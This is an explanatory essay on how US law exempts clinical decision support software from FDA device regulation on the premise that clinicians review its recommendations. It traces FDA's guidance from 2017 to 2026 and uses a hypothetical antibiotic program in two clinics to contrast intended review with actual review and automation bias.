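# Intended versus actual human oversight in the regulation of AI-assisted medical software

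## What does it mean to exempt medical software because a human reviews it?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's illness. It ranges from pop-up warnings that two drugs interact to programs that rank chemotherapy options for a particular patient using a database of clinical studies. Because this software has a medical purpose, it would ordinarily be regulated as a medical device, like pacemakers and X-ray machines. US legislators have exempted some of it, largely because a doctor, nurse or pharmacist can reject its recommendations before they affect the patient. Such an exemption can depend on whether the maker intends a clinician to decide or on whether a clinician actually does, and which one the law requires matters when practice differs from the maker's intent.

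### What device status brings

In the United States, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. *FDA Oversight*, a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), gives the example of a program that transcribes a doctor's notes. Transcription alone would probably fall outside FDA's remit, but if the program began to suggest diagnoses, FDA could regulate that function as a device. The agency looks at each function separately, so a single product can include both device and non-device functions.

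"Intend" has a technical sense here. FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online guide for developers, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. Their private thoughts don't determine it. FDA can infer the intent from their claims about the product, its design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. A company that built a program to choose cancer drugs and marketed it to oncologists for that purpose would probably gain little by printing "for information only" on the box.

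FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* lists the duties that come with device status. The manufacturer must register its establishment, list its products, and follow labeling rules. It must also run a quality management system under a regulation that adopts the international standard ISO 13485 and took effect in its present form on 2 February 2026. FDA inspects manufacturing facilities for compliance. The manufacturer must report to FDA any incident in which a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, as well as certain malfunctions.

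The review a device needs before sale depends on its risk. Most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, need none. Most in Class II need a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Most in Class III need premarket approval, which requires clinical data. Devices with low or moderate risk and nothing comparable on the market can instead go through de novo classification.

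Device regulation offers less protection than it may seem to. Many AI-enabled devices have come through the 510(k) route, which Sandalow and colleagues note often involves no clinical trial. Still, someone outside the company has looked at the evidence before the product reaches patients, and there is a channel for reporting harm afterwards. Device law provides neither safeguard for software outside the device definition. The clinician who reads the software's recommendation may therefore be the first person outside the company with both the chance and the expertise to notice that it is wrong.

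### Exclusion and enforcement discretion

Software can escape these duties in two ways that look much alike from a hospital's side and differ a good deal in law.

One form of exemption is exclusion from the legal definition of a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software function. FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the current definition, which ends with this exclusion. Clinical decision support (CDS) software is excluded if it meets four criteria, one of which concerns whether the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation. FDA calls software that meets all four "non-device CDS", and its maker owes FDA none of the duties above.

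The other is enforcement discretion, in which the product remains a device but FDA announces that it does not intend to enforce some or all of the requirements against it. FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* sorts software functions into three groups: those that are not devices, those that are devices but for which FDA exercises enforcement discretion, and those that are devices and the focus of its oversight. FDA usually exercises this discretion because the device is low risk. A typical example is a program that automates a simple task for a health care provider, which its maker need not register or submit for review.

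Enforcement discretion is easier to undo than an exclusion, because it is FDA's own policy while an exclusion is written into the statute. According to *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024), an explainer for innovators from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency keeps the right to enforce the rules later if unforeseen risks emerge. NIH therefore advises developers to document why they think their product qualifies and to keep checking that it still does. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force, describes one way to undo an exclusion without new legislation. After notice and a comment period, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can issue a final order finding that a software function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

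Both arrangements are exemptions in a loose sense. The meaning of "exempt" also varies between countries. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* explains that in Australia, decision support that the regulator "exempts" from registration is still regulated, but under a light-touch regime.

### Why a reviewing clinician counts as a safeguard

The idea is much older than the Cures Act. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* recounts that a 1987 FDA draft policy on computer products exempted several kinds of product from registration, listing and premarket notification, including products that gave an opportunity for "competent human intervention". A second draft in 1989 kept this exemption. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes a related FDA exception for expert systems (programs that apply stored specialist knowledge to a case) where clinical judgment and experience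 "can be used to check and interpret a system's output".

There are three likely reasons for the exemption. First, a clinician has seen the patient and knows things that the program does not. FDA describes the clinician as combining the software's recommendation with "other information and factors" of which he or she is aware. Second, the clinician holds a licence or certificate, so a separate body of law already governs his or her competence. Third, unlike an infusion pump, a recommendation affects the patient only when someone acts on it.

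Under FDA's guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers, rather than to health professionals, meets the definition of a device. The legal status of the same program giving the same advice can therefore depend on who reads it. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that also considers who uses the software. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable, and that it raises a similar question about generalists using tools outside their specialty. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, describes a general framework in which risk rises as software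 becomes more directive or autonomous, and as the consequences of an incorrect output grow. The paper does not change the law. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* presents it as a basis for discussion only, and Covington points out that it does not settle which generative functions are devices.

Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 5 cases out of 100. If clinicians catch four of those errors, one reaches a patient; if they catch none, all five do. The share they catch, called the detection rate, measures how much their review protects patients from the software's errors. Reviewers can also cause harm by rejecting correct advice, which is called a wrong override. The detection rate is not the same as a clinician's skill when working alone, because seeing the software's answer first may change their judgement. Researchers have measured the detection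 rate in several settings, but the US criteria do not specify one.

*Genetic database software as medical devices* cites lawyers who argue that increasingly complex and inscrutable algorithms are "eroding" the old exception for software whose results a human reviews, because a reviewer cannot meaningfully question a result without being able to see how the software reached it.

### Intention, design and conduct

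A legislator who wants to exempt medical software because a human reviews it has to decide which fact about the review the exemption will depend on. There are at least three options.

The rule could be an intent test, based on whether the maker meant the clinician to decide or to carry out the program's decision. The maker has most of the evidence before the first sale, in its labels, marketing and specifications.

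The exemption could depend on whether the software's design makes human review possible. A clinician can hardly review a recommendation without knowing which patient information it was based on, or with only thirty seconds to act. An assessor can check what information the product shows and how much time it allows, and can test whether trial users understand the explanation. FDA notes that some developers may need to do such usability testing.

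The rule could instead depend on whether a human reviewer determined the outcome when the software was used in a particular hospital on particular cases. Nobody can fully apply this actual-review test before the software is sold, because those reviews have not happened yet, and review practices may differ from one ward to the next.

Intended review, an understandable explanation and actual review do not guarantee one another. A maker can intend careful review but ship an explanation that no one understands. A clinic may use a well-explained program even though nobody there reads the explanation. An experienced physician may also reject an opaque recommendation because she knows the drug is wrong for her patient, whatever the maker intended.

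FDA's older formulas set different tests. One concerned whether a product provided an "opportunity" for competent intervention, which is a matter of design. The expert-systems exception covered software "intended to involve" such intervention, which is a matter of purpose. The present US criterion combines the two, since the maker must intend to enable independent review. On its face, it does not require that any review take place.

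European law has a similar gap. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* locates the main difficulty in distinguishing software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives it. The law draws this line by the product's intended purpose, but an AI system's practical influence on its users depends on how they behave. *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application*, a survey of machine learning in the care of older patients, argues that the American distinction between software that "recommends" and software that "drives" also blurs easily, and that clinicians may rely heavily on tools that never needed formal approval. Both papers argue from how the categories work and do not show how often such heavy reliance happens.

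### Rubber-stamp review and automation bias

Two terms describe what can go wrong with the reviewer, and they are worth keeping apart.

Rubber-stamp review is human approval without an assessment that could have changed the result, as when a doctor would have approved whatever appeared on the screen. A doctor who weighs a recommendation, finds it sound and approves it has reviewed it, even though the prescription is the same as it would have been without her.

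Automation bias is people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. FDA distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice, for example by prescribing penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy because the program proposed it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them to, for example by overlooking failing kidneys when the program raised no warning. The agency adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, since the user has too little time to consider other information.

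Failing to assess the software's output and trusting it too much can each occur without the other. A tired doctor with forty approvals in the queue may click through them all without assessing any, even while thinking the software is rubbish. Another may read every line and make a real assessment, but a skewed one, because they give the software's answer more weight than it deserves.

Frequent agreement therefore does not by itself show rubber-stamping. Suppose a program is right in 99 cases out of 100. A reviewer who catches every error will accept 99 of its recommendations, and one who never looks will accept all 100. Frequent disagreement does not by itself show careful review either. If a program is right in 95 cases out of 100 and doctors change 12 of its recommendations, at least 7 of those changes overrode a correct recommendation, assuming each case has a single correct answer. In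 medicine there is often no single correct answer, which makes the raw percentages even harder to interpret.

### Two clinics

In a hypothetical case that illustrates these distinctions, a program recommends a single antibiotic for a patient from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic prescriptions. It states the basis for its choice, and the label tells doctors to consider the recommendation and decide for themselves. The designer sincerely intended doctors to do so.

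Suppose two clinics install the software. In clinic A, doctors read the stated basis for each recommendation and change 12% of the recommendations. In clinic B, doctors accept 99% of them, spending a median of four seconds on each. The software, its label and its designer's intent are the same in both clinics.

The invented program closely resembles one in FDA's guidance. Because it names one specific drug instead of a list of options, it does not qualify for the statutory exclusion. FDA says it intends to exercise enforcement discretion over such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise meets all the criteria, including the one about independent review. If the program meets those conditions, it is still a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, partly because of the role the clinician is expected to play.

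The figures suggest, but do not quite establish, that clinic B's doctors approve recommendations without really reviewing them. Four seconds is very little time to read an explanation, but the doctors may examine the patient first, choose a drug, and only then open the program to compare its recommendation with their own. Or clinic B's patients may be more routine than clinic A's, and the recommendations nearly always right. The figures also do not show how many of clinic A's changes were improvements.

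Suppose someone found that the doctors in clinic B approve whatever the program shows them. Under an intent test, the program would still have the same legal status in both clinics, and clinic B's patients would get neither FDA's review nor the doctor's. Under an actual-review test, its status could differ between the clinics, and the maker could take on a device manufacturer's duties because of how a customer's staff behave, even if it changed nothing in the product.

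## What does the US exemption require of the human reviewer?

The US exemption for clinical decision support, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, places no duty on the clinician. Congress added it through the Cures Act in 2016. All four of its criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do, so a maker can meet them before any clinician has seen a recommendation. Clinicians' behaviour matters only indirectly, when FDA considers whether people in their position could review the software's advice.

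### The first three criteria

Criterion 1 excludes from the exemption any software intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system", such as the electrodes that record a heartbeat. In its guidance of 29 January 2026, FDA interprets "pattern" as repeated measurements. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is therefore ordinary medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. FDA also treats genetic sequences as patterns. It acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling.

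Software that fails this criterion is a device even if a human reviews its output. One of FDA's examples is a program that draws up a radiation treatment plan from a patient's scans for a clinician to review. The program would still be a device if the clinician redrew every plan. FDA explains this largely by noting that it has regulated such products as devices for many years.

Under Criterion 2, the maker must intend the software to display, analyse or print medical information about the patient or general medical information, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. In 2022 FDA interpreted "medical information about a patient" as the sort of information that clinicians normally exchange in a clinical conversation. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that nobody could be sure what that covered. Since January 2026, patient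 information has qualified if "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed papers, support its relevance to the patient's care.

Criterion 3 is the first to mention a human. It requires that the maker intend the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. FDA includes anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to give care, from physicians to licensed practical nurses and technologists. It interprets "recommendations" to mean that the output may inform or influence the professional's decision but may not replace or direct her judgement. In FDA's view, a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not meet the criterion. For example, software can qualify if it gives a ranked list of treatments for an irregular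 heartbeat, but not if it names a single treatment.

Congress also excluded some software from the exemption, regardless of what its maker intends. Software that meets the statutory test for Class III, the highest-risk class of device, is still regulated, as is software for making and transfusing blood products.

### Criterion 4, phrase by phrase

The reviewer's role depends on the exemption's fourth criterion. The maker must intend the software to let the professional "independently review" the reasons behind each recommendation. In the second half, Congress gave the purpose of this review: "it is not the intent that" the professional "rely primarily" on any recommendation when deciding on a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

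The first half requires only that the maker intend the software to let the professional review the basis of a recommendation. Congress did not require the professional to do this review, or the software to make it possible. As the law professors Evans and Ossorio (2018) point out in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, the software does not have to succeed in explaining itself to physicians.

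The words "it is not the intent that" make the second half of the clause a test of intent rather than of fact. Had Congress written "so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendations", a maker whose customers relied heavily on its product would have had trouble qualifying for the exemption. The actual wording is rather odd, because letting a doctor check the reasons for a recommendation may well make her less dependent on it, but it is hard to see how that could stop the maker from intending her to rely on it. Perhaps the clause makes most sense if the first half is treated as evidence for the second, since a maker that has taken the trouble to show its software's reasoning presumably doesn't want doctors to follow it blindly.

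The phrase "rely primarily" allows some reliance on the program's answer, possibly a good deal, but Congress did not specify how much weight a doctor can give the answer before relying primarily on it. The clause also does not specify whose intent matters. Evans and Ossorio take it to be the manufacturer's, which fits FDA's general rule that intended use is the objective intent of those responsible for the labeling. On this reading, a hospital's intent would not count, even if it bought the software so that inexperienced staff could follow it without much thought.

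FDA does not ask developers to show how clinicians use a product after buying it, so when it sometimes paraphrases the criterion as if it required actual review, the wording seems to be shorthand. For instance, it writes that the software must enable professionals to review the basis of recommendations "so that they do not rely primarily" on them.

When doctors treat the program's answer as the decision, Evans and Ossorio class this as off-label use, meaning use for a purpose outside the labeled one. Off-label use is lawful, and another section of the Act bars FDA from interfering with a practitioner's use of a legally marketed device on her own patient. FDA therefore can't stop doctors from relying on software that was exempted from regulation on the premise that they wouldn't rely on it. If a patient is injured, liability generally falls on the doctor, not the manufacturer.

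Evans and Ossorio considered whether the criterion was enforceable. FDA usually has to accept a maker's own statements of intent, even when there is evidence that doctors misuse the product. They argue, however, that FDA can reject a stated intent that the product cannot fulfill. If software is so opaque that its intended users are unlikely to understand the basis of its advice, FDA can reject the claim that the maker meant them to review that basis. To do this, FDA needs a way to tell opaque software from software that a doctor can follow, and its successive interpretations of Criterion 4 have largely been attempts to find one.

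### From the 2017 draft to the 2022 guidance

FDA's first attempt was strict. *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), a draft, proposed that users should be able to arrive at the software's recommendation without its help, and that the sources behind it should be publicly available. That standard is hard to meet for software that may be useful because it finds what a clinician would miss. On other points the draft was looser than anything FDA has issued since. Its examples of software that was not a device included a program that suggests raising a ventilated patient's oxygen supply by a set amount when the patient's blood readings fall within a certain range. The program makes a single specific suggestion for someone with acute respiratory distress syndrome, and it would probably not qualify for the exemption today because the decision is time-critical.

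Evans and Ossorio were disappointed with the draft because FDA had cleared only the simplest systems, which they likened to electronic libraries, and had not discussed machine learning. They suggested that FDA might convene experts to decide what makes software intelligible, for example whether an explanation may involve 50 variables or only 5. Alternatively, it could require developers to show the software's output to a panel of doctors and ask whether it made sense to them. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Overhauls its Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support CDS Software* (2019) reports that most of industry's criticism instead concerned the emphasis on Criterion 4, since FDA had made transparency decisive regardless of how risky a product was.

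FDA's second draft, issued in September 2019, no longer required clinicians to be able to reach the recommendation alone, and it allowed developers to supply information in place of public sources. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* described this as a more lenient reading. The developer now had to describe the software's logic and underlying data in plain language, however complex or proprietary the software was.

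The 2019 draft also had a table for sorting software, with a column headed "Can the User Independently Review the Basis?" FDA explained in a note under the table that the column concerns whether the software is "intended for the purpose of enabling" the user to do so, which makes it a question of intent even though the heading looks like a question of fact. Akin Gump's *New Draft Policy on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) traces this approach to the 2017 draft and describes it as treating the professional's ability to review as a proxy for the developer's intent.

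The FDA reasoned that a practitioner who can't evaluate the basis of a recommendation would be relying primarily on the recommendation. But a practitioner who can evaluate the basis may still rely primarily on the recommendation, because they may not bother to evaluate it.

The 2019 draft also proposed basing enforcement on risk, an idea FDA later abandoned. It used a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, that ranks software by how much its information matters to a decision and how serious the patient's condition is. FDA did not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that only informed decisions about non-serious conditions, even if the maker did not intend clinicians to be able to review the basis for its recommendations and they would therefore rely primarily on the software.

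According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, FDA received 108 comments on the draft, and the final guidance of September 2022 dropped the risk grid and completely rewrote other parts. The final guidance also introduced the concept of automation bias, mainly under Criterion 3. FDA argued that users are more likely to accept a single output as correct without considering other information, and that urgency makes this bias worse. Software that gave one specific answer or supported time-critical decisions therefore failed Criterion 3. Gonzalez and Newberger quote a further sentence under which any software that produced a risk score for a specific disease also failed. FDA based these rules on a view of how real reviewers behave, but applied that view to the product by using it to decide what counts as a "recommendation".

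Many in the industry thought FDA had gone beyond the statute, and in February 2023 a trade group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the agency to rescind the guidance. *Trade Group Pushes Back on FDA's Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, from Epstein Becker Green, the law firm whose attorney filed the petition, reports that the group wanted FDA to accept single recommendations and to stop treating urgency as automatically disqualifying. The National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026) reports that the group also objected that the final text differed materially from the draft the public had commented on. Scott Gottlieb, FDA's commissioner from 2017 to 2019, also criticised the newer policy in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) asked the agency what evidence it had reviewed on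 automation bias and whether any adverse event reports showed harm to patients.

FDA initially upheld the guidance, rejecting two petitions against it on 17 January 2025 (Ropes & Gray, *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health*, 2025).

### What FDA changed in 2026

Less than a year later, on 6 January 2026, FDA conceded some of the points it had just defended, without a formal comment period. Commissioner Martin Makary presented the revision as a boost to innovation and, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026), announced that FDA was also developing a new regulatory framework for AI.

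The main change is that FDA now exercises enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Lawyers disagree about the legal effect. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) overstates the change by telling clients that such software can now count as non-device CDS. As Gonzalez and Newberger explain, the software still fails Criterion 3 and is still a device, and FDA has merely chosen not to regulate it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) agrees that the agency's interpretation of the statute is unchanged, and adds that FDA has not explained how a developer should determine when only one option is "clinically appropriate".

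FDA treated risk scores similarly. It deleted the sentence under which they all failed Criterion 3, but it did not declare that they pass. In its examples, enforcement discretion covers software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. It does not cover software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily heart rate and oxygen readings, because FDA regards that output as specific and time-critical.

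### What FDA looks for under Criterion 4

FDA makes the intent test concrete mainly by recommending what developers should disclose. The software or its labeling should identify the intended use, the intended professional user and the patient population. It should list the inputs, explain how to obtain them and state what quality they must have. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and with what data, so that clinicians can judge whether those data represent their own patients. The output should flag what is unknown about the individual patient, such as a missing or corrupted value. Developers do not have to follow these recommendations if they use another approach that enables independent review.

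The list is much the same as in 2022, but FDA now accepts a "summary of the general approach" and warns against information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this change on behalf of companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. The change may also help reviewers, since a busy doctor is more likely to read a paragraph than a validation report. However, the doctor may have less information to check the summary against.

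The revision does little to settle how a doctor could review the output of a machine-learning system. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" in a parenthesis, next to expert panels and meta-analysis, in a list of methods that a developer might summarise. Covington is therefore nearly right to call the guidance silent on AI, as are Gonzalez and Newberger, who write that it doesn't specifically mention AI. FDA does not explain how to present a neural network's reasoning so that a nurse or a cardiologist could question it, which is the gap that Evans and Ossorio identified in the first draft.

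Two of FDA's examples show how much can depend on disclosure. Both programs rank treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression, by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. In both cases the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. The cancer program meets Criterion 4. The depression program fails because it does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the warnings and contraindications from the treatments' labeling. The distinction is sensible, since clinicians can't check studies they can't open, but FDA does not consider how many oncologists would open them.

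FDA comes closest to considering reviewers' actual behaviour when a decision is urgent. Software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet Criterion 4, because the clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the recommendation. A maker can't avoid this prediction about reviewers by printing "for independent review" on the label. But the prediction is based on the kind of decision, not the workplace, so routine prescribing does not become time-critical when a clinic is so overbooked that its doctors have four seconds for each prescription. Covington points out that FDA has never defined the term.

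Another factor, the "level of software automation", is even vaguer. FDA doesn't list any levels or indicate which would be too high. The term was clearer in 2022, when the agency explained it through the difference between a single answer and a list of options. That explanation is gone, so developers now have little guidance on what the term means.

Finally, FDA writes that "in some cases" developers may need to perform usability testing to find out whether their product meets Criterion 4. This, at least, might require someone to watch a clinician use the software. FDA does not specify which cases, how many clinicians should take part, or what result would count as a failure. The idea resembles a much weaker version of the panel of doctors that Evans and Ossorio proposed in 2018. A good test could show that nurses understand an explanation when asked to read it, but that would not show whether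 they read it at the end of a night shift.

### Did FDA drop automation bias?

Some readers took the January revision to mean that FDA was no longer concerned about over-reliance. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the agency removed its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, and concludes that clinicians could now use software in more ways without it counting as a device.

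FDA kept most of its discussion of automation bias, however, and moved it from the section on Criterion 3 to the section on Criterion 4. There, the guidance of 29 January still defines automation bias, describes the errors it causes and warns that urgency makes it worse. Cooley and Gonzalez and Newberger both describe the move.

The guidance was easy to misread. A further article in the National Law Review pointed out that the 6 January version still referred to time-critical decisions under Criterion 3, possibly by oversight. FDA deleted the reference on 29 January and called this a minor correction. But the examples at the end of the guidance still describe several programs for urgent situations, including a sepsis alarm, as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", so developers of such programs are no better off than before.

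FDA did drop one part of its 2022 argument, the claim that clinicians are more likely to accept a single output uncritically. That claim would have been hard to reconcile with a policy of not enforcing the rules against single-output software. FDA offered no evidence that the claim was wrong. The *Stranger Things* article infers that the agency now accepts that one recommendation doesn't automatically compromise a clinician's independence, since the clinician must still decide whether it suits the patient. But clinicians also had to make that decision in 2022, when FDA worried that they might not make it properly.

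The evidence FDA cites is thin. Cooley complains that the agency still supports its concern with a single publication from 2004, a paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision systems from an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference. The paper may well be right about doctors, but FDA can't use it to estimate how often they miss an error in a drug recommendation.

### FDA's paired examples

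FDA uses paired examples to show where its new enforcement discretion ends. The two programs in each pair do much the same job, but one changed detail brings the second back under full oversight. Shortened versions of some pairs follow.

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA oversees as a device | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Urgency |
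| The same cardiovascular program | Also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | Input |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway | Recommends pathways for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
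| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image itself | Input |

FDA gives no information about how clinicians respond to either version in any pair. For the programs in the left-hand column, it describes the role that the maker assigns to the health care professional (HCP), either in phrases such as "for an HCP to consider" or by noting that the professional should review, revise and finalise the output.

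The first pair shows that urgency is a rough proxy for the time available to review. The two programs can use and display the same data and differ only in their prediction period. FDA presumably reasons that a warning about the next 24 hours demands immediate action. Yet a family doctor with a ten-minute appointment may have less time to examine a long-range risk score than a hospital team has to examine a one-day forecast. Gonzalez and Newberger also find it unclear which prediction periods between these extremes would qualify. The lung transplant example suggests that 90 days is long enough, at least for planning an operation, but developers have to guess about periods between a day and three months.

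### The antibiotic program under the four criteria

The program that the two hypothetical clinics installed passes Criterion 1 because it uses no images or signals. It would fail that criterion if it also read spectroscopy data from a sample. Its inputs are ordinary medical information, so it passes Criterion 2 as long as accepted sources support their relevance to the choice of drug.

The program advises doctors about treatment, as Criterion 3 requires, but it fails the criterion because it names only one drug. Its maker must then rely on FDA's enforcement discretion, which depends on the claim that only one antibiotic is clinically appropriate. That will be true for some infections, but for others a guideline may list several acceptable drugs, and the claim would be hard to defend. The maker could easily fix this by showing a ranked list, which FDA accepts under Criterion 3. The redesigned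 program would no longer need enforcement discretion and, if it met Criterion 4, would not be a device, even if the doctors in clinic B kept approving whichever drug came first.

Whether a program meets Criterion 4 depends on facts about the product that the maker controls. Besides a stated basis for the recommendation and a label telling doctors to decide for themselves, FDA would look for the intended patient population, an account of how the maker validated the algorithm, and a warning when information such as the record of earlier prescriptions is missing. The maker would also have to keep the program away from emergencies, because a version for patients with suspected sepsis would probably count as time-critical. If the maker does all this, the program meets the criterion in both clinics, regardless of how long their doctors look at a recommendation or how often they change one.

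### An accidental standard

FDA wrote the guidance to mark where its own authority ends, but it may have a wider influence. In *An Incidental Standard for Medical AI*, the legal scholar Price (2026) calls it a powerful "quasi-standard" from a surprising source. Price argues that in telling developers which AI systems it does not regulate, FDA has set out in considerable detail one influential vision of how humans and AI should interact in medical practice. Developers have good reason to build what FDA describes, because doing so spares them the duties of a device manufacturer.

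As the exemption is meant to work, a qualified professional who is not in a hurry receives advice along with the reasons for it and the gaps in the data, then decides for herself. This is a fairly demanding standard for software design, but it sets no minimum for the review itself. FDA doesn't specify how long the professional should spend on a recommendation or what share of the software's errors she should catch. FDA is also poorly placed to find out whether practice matches the intent, because it gets no mandatory injury reports for exempt software. Such reports might reveal if professionals were not reading the explanations.

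## Can the way software is actually used bring it back under FDA regulation?

How clinicians use a program can affect its legal status even under an intent test. Their use can be evidence of what the maker really intended, or that the software is dangerous enough to lose its exclusion. In either case, FDA must first learn how clinicians are using the software.

### What a maker's knowledge proves

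The current text of FDA's rule on intended use is in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4). One circumstance that can show a maker's objective intent is that the product is, with the maker's knowledge, "offered or used for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised". A maker's knowledge of how its customers use the product can therefore matter.

FDA took six years to settle how much a firm's knowledge of an unapproved use should matter. Under the old wording, a manufacturer that knew of such a use had to provide adequate labeling for it. FDA proposed deleting that sentence in 2015. In January 2017 it issued a different version, based on the "totality of the evidence", but industry groups petitioned against it and FDA never let it take effect. Under the current version, issued in August 2021, FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely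 on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe or use its device that way. One commenter wanted FDA to delete "solely", because the word implies that FDA could combine a firm's knowledge with other evidence. FDA kept the word, explaining in the Federal Register (2021) that such knowledge may be among the evidence it considers.

The proviso applies only to a device that is "approved, cleared, granted marketing authorization, or exempted from premarket notification", so it doesn't cover non-device CDS. FDA adds in a footnote that its position on knowledge does not extend to products not yet legally marketed as medical products, which it defines as drugs and devices. The single-drug version of the hypothetical antibiotic program is a device, but it probably falls outside the proviso too. FDA has said it won't enforce the premarket requirements, but the program's maker has not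 satisfied any of them or received a formal exemption from one.

Somewhat perversely, a company that took its software through FDA review can know that doctors use it in unapproved ways without that knowledge alone giving the software a new intended use, but a company that avoided review has no such assurance. Knowledge alone would not necessarily defeat that company's exemption, because FDA's general approach is to weigh all the relevant evidence. FDA notes, however, that a single piece of evidence may settle the matter in some cases.

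Section 801.4 also may not fit the problem. It defines "intended uses" for a few other regulations and doesn't mention the decision support exclusion. But FDA describes it as covering the evidence for whether a product is intended to be a device at all, so FDA would probably judge intent under Criterion 4 the same way. The harder problem is that the rule concerns use for a different *purpose*. Doctors in clinic B use the program to choose antibiotics, as the label proposes, and differ from those in clinic A only in how heavily they seem to rely on it. FDA would have to argue that relying primarily on a recommendation is a different use from considering it. That seems a fair reading of Criterion 4, and Evans and Ossorio's view that such reliance is off-label use supports it. But the court cases that FDA cites are about quite different products.

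### When the label is a pretence

Most of those cases concern sellers who denied an obvious intended use. A federal appeals court wrote that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent". In a 1992 case in federal court in Puerto Rico, a manufacturer whose surgeons' gloves were stored in a rodent-infested facility argued that it had not intended them for medical procedures. The court held that the gloves were devices because the only customer, the US government, bought gloves solely for medical use. In another case, a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense labeled "not for human consumption". The judge told the jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information, and they convicted the defendants.

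The fake incense cases were about whether a product was a drug or a device at all. Decision support software clearly has a medical purpose, so a dispute over software sold to customers in a hurry would be about whether the maker meant the doctor to decide. The same method should still apply. A label telling doctors to decide for themselves is evidence of intent, but stronger evidence can outweigh it.

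Marketing can show that a company intends a use its label disclaims. A company promotes such a use if it advertises that doctors can approve a recommendation in four seconds, or tells clinics that they can stop paying for time spent on review. A general promise of speed is more ambiguous, because a program may save time by gathering the patient's earlier prescriptions on one screen, which makes review easier. A promise to save the time that doctors spend deciding would count against the maker.

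Design can also contradict a label. Several commenters asked FDA to remove "design or composition" from the rule, and it refused. Its examples in the Federal Register are a stent whose size suits a use other than the one the maker claims, and a spacer with holes sized for a thicker liquid than the one on the label. A bulk-approval button might be the software equivalent. If a doctor can approve forty prescriptions with one click, the maker has at least allowed for the possibility that she won't consider each one, although she may have read all forty first. Software that lets a prescription go ahead unless the doctor objects in time is probably stronger evidence against the maker, because the prescription can then go ahead without anyone having looked at it.

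One-click approval of a single recommendation proves little, since people approve most things on a computer with one click. It would be more suspicious if accepting took one click while rejecting took three screens and a typed justification, or if the maker had put the explanation where few doctors would find it. Even then, there might be an innocent reason, such as a hospital wanting written justifications for rejections so that it can learn from them.

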